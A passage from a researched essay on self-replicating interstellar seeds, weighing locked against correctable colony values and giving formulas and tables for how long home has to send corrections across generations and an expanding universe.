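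Bandwidth is a serious obstacle in flight but much less of one after landing. At 80 bits a second, a probe would receive about 1.5 gigabytes over the 4.8 years that pass on board, while a large present-day AI model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. After landing, the colony can spread out a much bigger receiver. Bailer-Jones describes a design by the physicist Philip Lubin in which a 20-watt laser at Proxima, with a 30-metre transmitter, sends 390 megabits per second to an array equivalent to a telescope 10 kilometres wide. If the laser were in our solar system and the array at Proxima, a colony could download a terabyte in six hours.

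A seed that could carry a mind with it would not need to receive one by radio or laser. The data would weigh little, since a gram of DNA can hold 5 × 10²⁰ bits, or about 60 million terabytes, according to Hippke and colleagues. The computer to run the mind would be the heavy part. Hein and Baxter estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s, although efficient software might need much less. A light seed would therefore have to land with a simple controller, build its computers from local rock, and only then start up a larger mind, either from its own storage or sent from home.

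Adding one gram to each probe's payload would take about 1,000 terawatt-hours of launch energy, roughly Japan's annual use of electricity. This estimate uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for Andromeda-style trips at 99% of light speed, where each gram of payload needs 167 grams at launch and home sends 40 probes per galaxy. Beaming the data stored in that gram to Andromeda with a one-gigawatt laser, through a transmitter and a receiver each 10 kilometres wide, would take about 285 years and 2,500 terawatt-hours at one bit per photon. These energy figures don't settle whether it is better to carry the data or beam it, because both methods could become more efficient. Laboratories have already reached 10 to 20 bits per photon, which would reduce the energy needed for beaming, and Hippke and colleagues think storage 200 times denser than DNA is feasible, which would reduce the energy needed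 for carrying.

Building a 10-kilometre receiver would take a colony's effort away from building factories. Carrying the data instead has its own problem, because stored data decays. Hippke and colleagues expect this damage to become a practical limit on trips of more than a million years. At 99% of light speed, a flight to Andromeda takes about 2.5 million years by home's clocks but only about 360,000 on board, though radiation hits harder at that speed. Home could also send most of its data later on heavier craft, once it no longer had to hurry. But no seed can carry what home learns after launch, and a slow data craft would bring it late. Over 10 light years, a craft at a tenth of light speed would take 100 years to deliver what a beam delivers in 10. The best design would probably have the seed carry a full copy of what home knew at launch and use its receiver for later changes.

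Hein and Baxter present the transmitted AI as an improvement in performance, but it would also replace the colony's values, because an AI brings its goals with it. A locked colony could accept the upgrade only after checking that the new mind had the old goals, and Nayebi proved that no such check works on every possible program. A seed that has to download its main mind after landing is therefore correctable, whatever its builders intended, and its values depend on the people who control the transmitter when that mind is sent. For a seed that flies to Andromeda at 99% of light speed, those people would live at least 25,000 years after the launch.

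## How each generation of launches narrows the window

Colonies can launch seeds of their own, and the farther a colony is from home, the later home hears about it. Home is generation 0, the colonies started by its seeds are generation 1, the colonies started by their seeds are generation 2, and so on. Home may send a correction because it has changed its mind (an unprompted correction) or in response to news from a colony (a prompted one). Inside a galaxy, each further generation leaves home less time for prompted corrections and more time for unprompted ones.

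### Launches that home hears about late

In the worst case, the colonies form a straight line leading away from home, with hops of *d* light-years and seeds that fly at speed *v*. A generation-*n* colony is then *nd* light-years away, so when it launches a seed, the news takes *nd* years to reach home. Home's answer has to go one hop farther, to the star the seed is heading for, which takes (*n* + 1)*d* years. The seed lands after *d*/*v* years, so the time home has to make up its mind is

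*d*/*v* − (2*n* + 1)*d*.

The window is more than zero only if *v* is below 1/(2*n* + 1). For home's own launches, *n* is 0 and the formula gives the window for a single flight.

The table applies it to hops of 10 light-years at a tenth of light speed and assumes that every colony launches as soon as it lands. Year 0 is home's first launch.

| Generation launching | Year of launch | Year home hears | Last year to send a message that beats the landing | Time left after the news |
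|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (home) | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 years |
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 180 | 70 years |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | 270 | 50 years |
| 3 | 300 | 330 | 360 | 30 years |
| 4 | 400 | 440 | 450 | 10 years |
| 5 | 500 | 550 | 540 | none |

Each generation of launches leaves home 20 fewer years to answer than the one before, ten because the news comes from farther away and ten because the answer has to go farther. If the seeds fly faster than a third of light speed, home can't answer even a generation-1 launch in time. At 1% of light speed, it can answer launches through generation 49.

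Hop length doesn't affect that speed limit, but longer hops still help because they cover the same distance in fewer generations. Real colonies would also spread sideways, and a seed that flies sideways ends up nearer to home than the formula implies, so home gets somewhat more time.

The builders could restore the lost time by requiring each colony to announce its launches in advance. Each year of notice adds a year to the window, so in the example a generation-*n* colony would need to give 20*n* years' notice to bring the window back to 90 years. At generation 50, that means waiting 1,000 years before each launch. Colonies that had dropped their rules would not wait, and neither would colonies of a rival civilization.

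A correction that arrives after a colony has landed can still change what the colony does next, but by then the colony may have descendants. Suppose a generation-20 colony, 200 light-years out, loses its ban on mining moons with life and starts launching seeds without it. Home learns of the fault 200 years later, and its correction reaches the colony 400 years after the fault. The correction overtakes the farthest of the new seeds in year 444, when four generations have already landed without the ban. These colonies could lie anywhere within 40 light-years of the faulty one, a region with about a thousand stars, though sound colonies would already hold many of those stars. If the seeds flew at half of light speed, the correction would not catch up until 800 years after the fault, which could by then have spread 400 light-years, among roughly a million stars.

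### Corrections that need no news

If home sends orders without waiting for news, it has more time to reach each later generation. The deadlines in the fourth column of the table get 90 years later with every generation, because the window for an unprompted message grows with distance. If seeds are still landing in generation 100, an order sent from home in year 9,000 can arrive before they land.

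A message also catches the frontier no matter when home sends it, because seeds travel slower than light and colonies slow the frontier further when they pause to build. Suppose home decides in year 1,000, when the frontier is 100 light-years out, that moons with life are off limits. The message catches the frontier 111 years later. By then 11 generations have landed under the old orders, and every later generation lands under the new ones.

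Home can repair its own mistakes over any number of generations, as long as the colonies keep listening and obeying. It is much less able to repair faults that begin in a colony, such as damaged memory or a bad decision about something nobody at home had imagined, because it must first hear about them. A usurper at home could also give every colony new goals, since this requires no reports from them. In a long chain of colonies, an order from a captured home can arrive before a colony's seeds land, while home's response to a fault in that colony arrives centuries after they land.

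### When space itself expands

This treats space as fixed, which is a safe assumption inside our galaxy and its neighbourhood, where gravity holds things together. Between distant groups of galaxies, space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a message can be sent too late to ever arrive.

Cosmologists keep track of this with comoving distance, the distance between two galaxies with the expansion divided out, so that it hardly changes as the galaxies drift apart. Let *a*(*t*) be the scale of space at time *t*, with today's scale as 1. In a short time d*t*, light crosses a comoving distance of d*t*/*a*(*t*), which shrinks as space grows. Added up from today to the end of time, these steps reach a finite total,

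*R*max = ∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*) ≈ 16.6 billion light-years.

The physicist Olson uses that value in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord gets 16.5 billion light-years and calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of the ones we can see.

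Olson treats *R*max as a travel budget. Anything that takes time uses up as much of the budget as light could have crossed meanwhile. A seed that flies a comoving distance *R* at speed *v* uses *R*/*v*, and each signal between the new colony and home uses *R*. Let *k* be the number of signals that pass in turn: one if the colony reports its arrival, two if home replies, three if the colony answers the reply. The budget runs out when

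*R*/*v* + *kR* = *R*max, so *R* = *v*·*R*max/(1 + *vk*).

With *k* = 0 this gives *v*·*R*max, the farthest distance that seeds can ever settle. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the share of the settled volume in which *k* signals are possible is 1/(1 + *vk*)³. At speeds close to light, colonies in only about an eighth of that volume can ever report home, and those in only about 1/27 can also get a reply.

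| Average speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Farthest settled distance (billion light-years) | Share that can report home | Share that can report and get a reply | Farthest distance for a reply (billion light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 75% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 26% | 4.3 | 50% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 30% | 13% | 4.2 |
| 80% | 13.3 | 17% | 6% | 5.1 |
| 99% | 16.4 | 13% | 4% | 5.5 |

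Faster expansion lowers the share of settled volume within reach of a reply from home, but the volume within reach still grows, as the last column shows. A civilization expanding at 99% of light speed has about 60 times as much volume within reach as one expanding at 10%. Its share is smaller because it settles even more volume beyond that.

"Can get a reply" is also a generous criterion, because the reply may arrive tens of billions of years after the seed lands. Suppose a seed travels at 99% of light speed to a galaxy 5 billion light-years away, which is inside the reply zone for that speed. It lands about 6 billion years from now. Its first report reaches home about 16 billion years from now, and home's reply reaches the colony about 41 billion years from now, when the colony is some 35 billion years old. A message arrives much sooner if home sends it without waiting for a report. The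 seed's flight uses 5.05 billion light-years of the budget and light's journey uses 5 billion, so any message that home sends within about 50 million years of launch arrives before the seed lands. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast and gradually lose speed as space expands, which would give home somewhat longer.

Home can also send instructions to colonies it will never hear from. A seed travelling at 99% of light speed would found a colony 10 billion light-years away about 16 billion years from now. The colony's reports could never reach home, but for nearly nine billion years home can send messages that will eventually reach the colony. Only those sent in about the first 100 million years will arrive before the seed does. A usurper could send messages during the same nine billion years. The expansion of space therefore cuts off news from most of the colonies long before it cuts off instructions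 to them, and if a bad instruction ruins a colony that cannot report, nobody at home will ever find out.

Cosmic expansion limits communication less at shorter distances. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the other 54 members of the Local Group, including Andromeda, so expansion doesn't limit how many messages they can exchange. The nearest large galaxy outside the group is NGC 300, six million light-years away. Olson calculates that about 2,770 signals, or some 1,400 questions with answers, could pass between it and us before the end of time. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the figure is about 70 signals. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, light will no longer be able to cross from our group to its neighbours. He thinks that civilizations before then would have to keep their outposts' goals in harmony and set each one off in a good direction.

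Colonies that can never report back will also be launched only if someone wants them. Olson considers an example of Bostrom's, a machine that gathers distant resources only to protect its home planet. It would gain nothing from settlements beyond reporting range, so it would stop there. But expansion would continue if each galaxy's settlers had their own reasons to settle the next one. Olson points out that it would then survive any amount of drift in their values, as long as they still wanted to expand for some reason. People who launch seeds that far presumably value the colonies for their own sake, as people care about great-great-grandchildren they will never meet, so they should care a great deal about what the colonies turn into.

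All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, reviews a large galaxy survey and finds a mild mismatch with that assumption. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year survey don't quite fit the leading theory either, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse. But Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, describes astronomers' relief at evidence that the acceleration continues. According to Ord, a limit like Olson's survives if dark energy thins out slowly, as long as expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, the limit would vanish, and a colony at any distance could eventually report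 home. The seven-eighths is therefore much less certain than the generation formula, which depends only on the speed of light.

### Choosing the number of generations

The home civilization doesn't have to let colonies launch at all. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three stages are enough to settle every star that anyone could ever reach, without a frontier that spreads from star to star. A probe needs no more energy to reach a far galaxy than a near one, only a longer coast between speeding up and braking. Stopping on the way wastes time while the universe's expansion carries galaxies out of reach.

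Seeds that travel at a tenth of light speed take 10,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away, whether they fly directly from home or in a chain of 100 equal hops with no pauses at the colonies. In both cases home has 9,000 years in which to send an unprompted correction that arrives before the landing. With the direct flight, home makes the only launch and knows everything about it. With the chain, a generation-99 colony decides on the last launch, and home can't overrule it in time. Even if home objects as soon as it hears of the launch, the objection arrives 1,890 years after the seed has landed.

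If the first crossing is long, home may be unable to correct even the second generation of seeds. A seed that reaches Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, would presumably launch others to the rest of that galaxy's stars. Home would need about five million years to hear of such a launch and answer it, but a seed crossing 50,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed would land in half a million. It would have to fly slower than 1% of light speed for home's answer to have a chance of arriving before it landed.

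Launching everything from home also takes more energy and reaches less territory. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that sending probes only to clusters or superclusters of galaxies, and spreading out from there, could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Olson's constant speed depends on seeds stopping at galaxies along the way and setting off again at full speed, because a coasting craft slows relative to the galaxies it passes. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, seeds that coast from home at half of light speed reach about a seventh of the volume that seeds hopping at a constant half of light speed would settle. At 99% of light speed, coasting seeds reach about two-thirds of the corresponding volume. A civilization with slow seeds would therefore give up most of its possible territory if it made every launch itself.

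A civilization could also wait before launching anything. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years puts only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and a delay of 50 million years about 1%. A civilization that launched immediately would have the same 50 million years to correct a seed on its way to a galaxy 5 billion light-years away, but only if the seed's receiver worked in deep space. Waiting would give it that time to reconsider without depending on a receiver, provided nobody else launched first.

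The mathematician Martin Barlow proposed the most detailed scheme for keeping many generations of probes under direction (Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*). His probes fly at 1% of light speed. The first go to between 10 and 100 of the nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and arrive 400 to 2,000 years after launch. Each colony spends about 1,000 years building a factory and then sends probes up to 100 light-years farther. Exploring the galaxy takes roughly ten million years and 1,000 generations. Every colony reports to the colony that launched it and receives updated instructions, so Earth directs the whole exploration through a tree of radio links. Barlow designed the scheme for exploring the galaxy, not settling it, so its instructions are mostly about strategy, but the same links could carry new values.

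Most colonies in Barlow's scheme are "end nodes", which explore their own system and stop, while the rest are "branch nodes", which also send out probes. After the first million or so systems, he suggests, each branch node could send about ten complete probes to found the next generation, and visit the other stars in its region with simpler craft that can't copy themselves. That would cut the number of full copies about a thousandfold, from the roughly 400 billion needed for every star in the galaxy to some 400 million. It is also safer than giving end nodes factories and forbidding them to launch, since a factory could start launching if its orders became corrupted, while a craft without the means to reproduce can't. Barlow would add software limits on the number of probes a factory may build and on the number of generations. These limits are locked values if no message can raise them.

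The slow probes make it practical for Earth to direct the expansion. With Barlow's numbers a flight takes 10,000 years, and Earth can reply to news of a launch before the probe lands for the first 49 generations, out to almost 5,000 light-years. That covers only a twentieth of the planned generations, but even the later replies come fairly soon compared with the length of the expansion. A colony 50,000 light-years out that finds complex life and asks for orders waits 100,000 years, which is less than 2% of the time the frontier took to get there. If the seeds traveled near light speed, the same wait would be twice as long as the expansion had taken to reach that colony.

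Barlow also gives the colonies a way to stop if humanity dies out or loses interest. Every 100 years the first colonies would ask Earth "Shall we continue?", and if 1,000 years passed without a yes, they would send an order down the tree to build no more probes. If the frontier were then 50,000 light-years away, the order would overtake it after four or five more generations. The rule limits how long the probes can spread without anyone in charge, but silencing Earth for 1,000 years would also end the mission. Barlow warns that allowing system updates would make the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses.

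### Letting parents correct their daughters

In Barlow's tree, a colony gets its instructions from its parent. If the parent only passes on what home has signed, it acts as a relay, and the delays are the same as before. The parent's strong nearby signal is useful, but even a colony 1,000 light-years from home could receive home's signal directly with a 10-metre telescope. Colonies that also listen to home would notice if a parent were holding messages back.

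A parent with its own authority to make corrections would have a window that never narrows, because it knows about its launches immediately and is only one hop from its daughters. In the example with 10-light-year hops, every parent has the same 90 years that home has for its own launches. By generation 5, only a parent or another near ancestor can hear of a seed's launch and correct the seed before it lands.

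Letting a parent colony correct its seeds assumes that the parent's values are still the ones home would want. If they aren't, the parent's mistakes spread to seeds that would otherwise have escaped them. Suppose a generation-3 colony launches ten sound seeds in year 300, and in year 340 damaged memory removes its ban on mining moons with life. If the seeds ignore their parent, they land in year 400 with the ban intact. If they obey it, an update the parent sends in year 340 removes the ban from all ten in flight. Home hears about it in 370, and its answer reaches the ten stars in 410, ten years after the landings. Each parent would also have power over its seeds much like home's, which would give a usurper a reason to seize it.

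It is also unclear whether daughters would keep accepting a parent's authority. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, and nobody knows how quickly cohesion fails beyond that. Messages from a parent 10 light-years away would take 40 times as long. Machines built to obey might tolerate a delay that would make a human colony restless, but the colonies that most need correcting may be the ones that have stopped obeying.

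Forethought argues that justice across such distances has to be local, which for a landed colony means enforcement inside its own system. As a middle option for seeds still in flight, the builders could require that a parent's orders also be signed by an ancestor *m* generations above the parent. The parent's proposal travels *m* hops up and the signed order travels *m* + 1 hops down, so the window is *d*/*v* − (2*m* + 1)*d*. This is the generation formula, except that the builders now choose *m* instead of it being the distance to home. If the grandparent must sign, *m* is 1 and the window is 70 years at every generation. Under this rule, the faulty colony of year 340 could not have changed its seeds' orders on its own.

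Requiring both the parent and the grandparent to sign an order protects against bad orders if their faults are independent, since both would have to be wrong for one to get through. But the parent grew from a seed the grandparent built, so a mistake in what the grandparent copied would be present in both and would lead both to sign the same bad order.

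## The case for correctable colonies

The argument for letting home, or a parent colony, change a seed's values after launch needs four premises:

1. The values that builders fix at launch will contain errors that later thought would find.
2. The seeds will leave before that thinking is finished.
3. Corrections can arrive in time to matter.
4. Home will judge better than the colony could.

Each premise rules out an easier way of getting good colonies. If the builders already had the right values, they could lock them in and leave out the receiver. If the thinking about values could finish before launch, home could correct them then. If corrections always came too late, the receiver would be useless. If the colony could judge as well as home, it could correct its own values.

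### Errors that later thought would find

Suppose a people who sacrificed human beings to a rain god had been able to launch seeds. They believed the killings kept their society alive, so they would have thought it reckless to let anyone drop the practice and would have locked it in. Their colonies would still be killing people today, long after people at home had learned what causes rain.

One reply is that the sacrificers wanted their society to survive, and were wrong about the weather rather than about what matters. If they had locked in that goal and let the colonies learn facts, the colonies would have worked out without a message from home that the killings did nothing for the harvest, and stopped. Some later moral errors also came from factual mistakes. For example, many supporters of eugenics in 1926 held false beliefs about heredity.

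But the sacrificers probably couldn't have told that survival was their goal and the killings only a means, because people tend to value a practice for its own sake after a few centuries. Priests who had to write down their deepest values might well have put "honour the rain god" first, and a colony locked to that goal would gain nothing from learning meteorology. An open channel protects against this mistake, which the people making it can't see.

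A more serious reply is that open values can change for the worse. A civilization that refuses to lock anything in could, five hundred years later, be ruled by a generation that loves human sacrifice for its own sake and does lock its values in. Most possible values would horrify us, so a long enough random walk through them would mostly pass through horrible ones. If home's values drift like that, a correctable colony's values will drift with them, and the founders would have done better to lock in their own imperfect ones. But if home's values change mainly because people hear better arguments, they will tend to move toward conclusions the founders could have reached themselves.

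History doesn't easily show which of these is closer to the truth, because people judge the past by the values it led to. The generation that loved human sacrifice would also see its history as progress. A fairer test is whether people could have been persuaded to change by arguments from what they already believed. The abolition of slavery in the United States partly passes. Slaveholders had signed a declaration that all men are created equal, and abolitionists quoted it against them. But abolition also took a war, and wars can spread bad values as easily as good ones. Ord also finds it unclear whether a civilization whose values drifted so far that its original aims failed would generally end up better or worse.

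So the premise is easiest to defend for contradictions in the founders' beliefs and for goals they worded badly. It is hardest to defend for changes in basic values that could not have been reached by argument from the founders' own beliefs, which are also the changes the founders would most want to prevent.

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that an AI system with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about ethics might correct itself and eventually reach the right view, while one with a slightly wrong moral view would more probably try to preserve it. Builders of a seed would therefore have more room for error if they gave it a way of reasoning instead of a finished list of goals. But this argument supports a colony that revises its own values at least as much as one that takes corrections from home.

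### Launching first and deliberating later

The home civilization has a reason to launch before it has finished deliberating if someone else might launch first. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers what would happen if a star system were much easier to defend than to conquer. Whoever settled it could hold it indefinitely. If the first to reach a system were also allowed to keep it, the groups with the most power in a short early period would control essentially everything from then on. He thinks that period could come surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research and industry, because small spacecraft need so little energy.

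*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts his case that such events could go either way and have lasting effects, but objects that he gives no evidence that anyone could predict whether those effects would make the future better on average. This is a good objection to locking in one's favourite values now. It is a weaker objection to correctable seeds, because the senders can put off choosing until they know more.

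A race would also leave less time to decide what to do with a galaxy. Probe design has a limit, since nothing can travel faster than light, and a civilization with very capable AI might get close to that limit before it had made this decision. Each competitor would have to launch as soon as its probes were ready, and until then it would want its computers working on probes rather than ethics.

In 2021 the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested a way to compete for space while still deliberating. He was replying to an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on how to separate deliberation from competition, so that people who take time to think don't lose out to those who don't. Under Finnveden's scheme, people at home send ships ahead to compete for space, and the ships follow any instruction that carries the right cryptographic signature. The people at home keep arguing and bargaining, and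 when they finish, they sign the result and transmit it to the ships.

A ship of this kind would need few values at launch. It would have to be able to travel, settle and defend itself, and it would have to leave nearly everything else undecided until the message came.

Finnveden himself noted that the parties to a bargain might be unable to check how each other's ships would react to a message. Suppose two blocs have each launched a thousand seeds and later agree that each will leave a tenth of its star systems untouched. The first bloc signs the order and transmits it in public. The second bloc can check the signature, but it can't tell whether the seeds also carry a hidden rule to ignore such orders, because the seeds are already light-years away. The blocs could have inspected each other's seeds before launch, but they would have had to agree on inspections while they were still racing.

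Christiano thought the scheme was feasible, because ships would probably travel slowly enough for a signal to reach them, and he expected it to be fairly painless if everything else failed. The main obstacle he saw was that whoever compromised home could then harm the colonies. But he doubted that anyone would need the scheme, because he expected deliberation to be fast. Minds that run on computers might think a million times as fast as human brains, while settlement takes decades to millennia. At that speed, 1,000 years of thought would take about nine hours. He allowed that deliberation might not finish until the end of the universe, but he thought the fast minds would get far enough to make clear agreements about space before anybody left the solar system.

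Finnveden answered that deliberation by flesh-and-blood people would be much slower, perhaps slow enough that the ships would go first. Christiano agreed that this deliberation would have to happen late. He had imagined it taking ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and wasn't sure that people would get that long. His best guess, which he didn't think was especially likely to be right, was that fast negotiators would first reach agreements protecting slower people's shares, and that many people would then make up their minds over years or decades.

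They differ on whose thinking counts. If fast minds can speak for everybody, home can settle most questions before launch, and a correctable seed would have little left to correct. But if people insist on making up their own minds, they need years, which a racing civilization may not have. Fast minds would also make the correction scheme easier. Home has only 37 days to correct a seed flying 10 light-years at 99% of light speed, but minds sped up a million-fold could do 100,000 years of thinking in that time.

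### What waiting costs

Home could also wait to launch its seeds until it has finished thinking. While it waits, the expansion of the universe would carry about three galaxies a year out of reach, but Ord thinks the share lost matters more than the number. That share is about one part in five billion a year, and he had already argued in *The precipice* (2020) that such a slow loss gives humanity no reason to rush. Christiano roughly estimates that waiting loses a billionth of the total value per year, which is five times higher but still tiny.

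On Ord's figure, waiting 1,000 years would lose one part in five million of the colonies' total value. Suppose the wait had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing an error that would otherwise halve the value of every colony. Avoiding that error would be worth one part in two thousand on average, or 2,500 times the loss from waiting. Ord thinks a single year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved a civilization's chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what it went on to do, by one part in five billion.

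A gain in speed would also make up for a delay, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a post about his work with Sandberg. The volume that seeds can reach grows as the cube of their speed, so a 0.1% increase in speed adds about 0.3% to the volume, while a million years of waiting removes about 0.02%. He advised taking plenty of time over the research and then travelling as fast as possible, except to the closest galaxies, where an early start matters more than a higher speed. But raising the speed from 99% to 99.1% of light speed also cuts the correction window by a tenth, so his advice suits a civilization that has finished thinking by the time it leaves.

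These estimates leave out rivals. If two groups have equally fast seeds and one waits 1,000 years while the other launches, the one that waits arrives second at every star. If systems are easy to defend, it loses every system the other group settles, and the figure of one part in five million does not apply. Waiting also gives rivals time to grow. If one state's robots doubled their numbers twelve times in a year, it would have 4,096 times as many as a state that started a year later. How much a group loses by waiting therefore depends mostly on whether everyone else waits too.

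In suggestions published by Forethought, MacAskill says that any new space law could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. A rule could also take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks such a clause could be adopted now without much resistance, because governments and companies seem to regard rapid expansion into space as almost impossible in the next 10 to 30 years.

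He also recommends making commitments temporary, in the spirit of Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later and took another four years to produce terms that were in force. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A 20-year ban on interstellar launches would likewise be easier to sign than a permanent one, but it would give people only 20 years to think if nobody renewed it.

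MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay, and that there may be only a few years between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and its start. 80,000 Hours also supports reflection before steps that are hard to reverse, but it warns that long delays may need more agreement between countries than is achievable, because companies want the profits and governments fear that their adversaries will dominate space. By contrast, the Forethought proposal for a guardian on every craft allows for delay so that people can reflect enough before deciding on the guardian's rules, perhaps waiting until technology is nearly mature and they know which dangers the rules have to cover.

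The expansion figure leaves out the risk that home might not survive the wait. Ord notes that independent settlements across many stars would make a civilization much harder to destroy, just as a species outlasts its individual members. If home had a one in 100,000 chance of destroying itself each year, waiting 1,000 years would reduce the expected value of the future by about 1%, which is 50,000 times the loss from delayed expansion. A few nearby colonies would provide most of the protection, though, so home wouldn't have to send seeds to every galaxy to get it.

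A usurper who seizes home during the wait can launch whatever seeds he likes, so waiting doesn't avoid that danger either. The strongest reason to want a correctable seed is that somebody else is about to launch. A home with no rivals and a safe planet gains only one part in five million by launching correctable seeds now instead of spending 1,000 years working on its values first. If leaving the channel open after that carried even a slightly larger risk of ruining the colonies, that home would do better to wait and then lock the colonies' values.

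### Late corrections and faster seeds

The same race that makes an early launch likely also favours fast seeds, which have the shortest correction windows. If people needed decades to agree on a correction, they would be too late to correct a seed sent to a nearby star at 99% of light speed, but they would have ample time to correct one on its way to Andromeda.

A correction can still matter if it arrives after the landing. Forethought's essay on path-dependence describes hypothetical spacecraft that each carry a general-purpose AI and tiny robots, which build an industrial base and then an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If the colony's star is like the Sun, it will burn for about another five billion years, so instructions that arrive 100 years after the landing would miss only one fifty-millionth of that time. The colony might also outlive its star. Ord expects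 that most of the lives a civilization could support would come after contact between galaxies becomes impossible, because that era lasts so much longer than the one before it.

Whether a correction arrives in time depends on what the colony has already done. A colony that has turned a moon into the wrong kind of factory can rebuild the factory, but no instruction will undo killing the only microbes within 50 light-years or running a million minds in misery for a century. The colony may also have launched seeds that home will struggle to catch. The premise that corrections can arrive in time is therefore strong for how colonies use most of their matter and energy, but weak for their first few irreversible actions. A colony that had to delay those actions would gain the most from an open channel.

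Home could also replace a bad seed by sending a better one after it. If the first seed travels at speed *v*₁ and a second leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂, the second passes the first at a distance of

*d*·*v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₂ − *v*₁) light-years.

This rearranges Sandberg's condition for a fast ship. The table applies it to a delay of 1,000 years and compares the new seed with a radio message sent on the same day.

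| Speed of the first seed (share of light speed) | Speed of the second seed | Distance at which the second seed passes the first | Distance at which a message passes the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 light-years | 111 light-years |
| 50% | 80% | 1,330 light-years | 1,000 light-years |
| 80% | 99% | 4,170 light-years | 4,000 light-years |
| 95% | 99% | 23,500 light-years | 19,000 light-years |
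| 99% | 99.9% | 110,000 light-years | 99,000 light-years |

If the first seeds are slow, later ones can overtake them almost everywhere, but this gets harder as the first seeds approach light speed. A seed travelling at 95% of light speed with a 1,000-year head start would stay ahead of one travelling at 99% for 23,500 light-years, which is most of the way to the centre of our galaxy. If the first seed travelled at 99%, a seed at 99.9% would have to cross more than the width of the galaxy's main disc to catch it. The faster seed would also need about three and a half times the kinetic energy per gram, and no one has yet worked out how to brake from that speed.

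The message always overtakes the old seed before a new seed can, and it takes far fewer resources to send, but the old seed has to be willing to listen to it. A new seed doesn't need the old seed's cooperation, so home could use one even against a locked seed. At a star 50,000 light-years away, a seed that left at 99% of light speed arrives about 1,130 years before one that left 1,000 years earlier at 95%. At the doubling time of Freitas's factory, the new colony's industry could double 21 times before the old seed arrived, growing about two-million-fold. If systems are easy to defend, the new colony could then refuse to let the old seed land. At a star 10,000 light-years away, the old seed arrives first and has the same advantage over the new one.

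A civilization might launch a slow seed on purpose, so that it could change its mind later by spending more on a faster one to overtake the first. One objection is that if home can already build the faster seed, the slow one is a waste, because the fast one will settle nearly everything first. The slow seed might still be worth sending as insurance against the death of home, but it would be a poor way to compete with rivals, who could also overtake it.

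### Whether home would judge better

Home starts with some advantages over a young colony. It has more people, and probably more disagreement among them. It hears from many colonies, so a discovery at one star can improve the rules at all the others. Its citizens live with the results of their own decisions. If the founders wrote a goal badly, people at home can notice from outside, while a colony that pursues the goal may see nothing wrong.

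The colony catches up with home, though. It knows its own system better than home ever will, and with enough local rock and starlight it can build as many computers as home has. If its minds run a million times as fast as human brains, a colony 10 light-years away has 20 million years of thinking time while it waits for home to answer one question. It's hard to believe that a civilization with that much time to think would always do worse than the one that launched it. If it did, the most likely cause would be a mistake present since launch that its own reasoning protected.

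Home might also stop learning. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may happen partly because older generations die and younger ones grow up with different views, as Max Planck thought happened in science. People who can live indefinitely and choose the preferences of the beings they create might end that process and entrench their current norms. Home would then send its colonies the same values for ever, so even colonies with working receivers would get no useful corrections.

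The case can also rest on home's right to decide, whether or not home is wiser than the colony. A bank manager may invest better than a customer but must still follow the customer's instructions. In Finnveden's scheme, the ships hold territory on behalf of people who are still bargaining over it, so a colony has no right to settle the bargain itself, however intelligent it becomes. But this argument makes the open channel a matter of ownership, so it would persuade only those who think that people on Earth can own a star system they will never see, including any minds that live there.

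Putting the deliberators on the ship would challenge home's role most directly. Finnveden listed three versions. The simplest is to send digital copies of a few leaders or owners, or very good predictive models of them, and hope that each decides well alone. A more ambitious version adds copies of everybody the leaders or owners might want to consult. In the most ambitious, the copies work out what bargain people on Earth would have reached, and each ship carries it out separately. Christiano thought that people could easily buy a share in every ship and put a trusted delegate on board, perhaps a copy of the adviser they would have relied on at home.

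Nobody has ever copied a human mind, but the stored data probably wouldn't weigh much. If a copy takes up 1,000 terabytes, about one byte for each connection between brain cells on a high estimate, a gram of storage as dense as DNA would hold about 60,000 people. The Earth's whole population would fit into about 130 kilograms, which a seed of Freitas's size could easily carry. A 30-gram seed could still carry copies of a town's population, but its colony would have to build computers before it could run them.

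Sending leaders alone would be a bad choice. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents, and that a dictator escapes that pressure. A copied president in charge of a galaxy, with no one else awake, would face even less of it, while a ship carrying 60,000 people would at least have an opposition.

Copies can also coordinate without signals. If every ship runs the same program on the same facts, every ship gets the same answer, however far apart they are. In this way, a thousand colonies could all work out the same division of the galaxies between two blocs. But once copies learn local facts, their answers may differ. To prevent this, the builders could keep local information from the bargaining copies until they agree, and let other minds apply the agreement to the actual planets.

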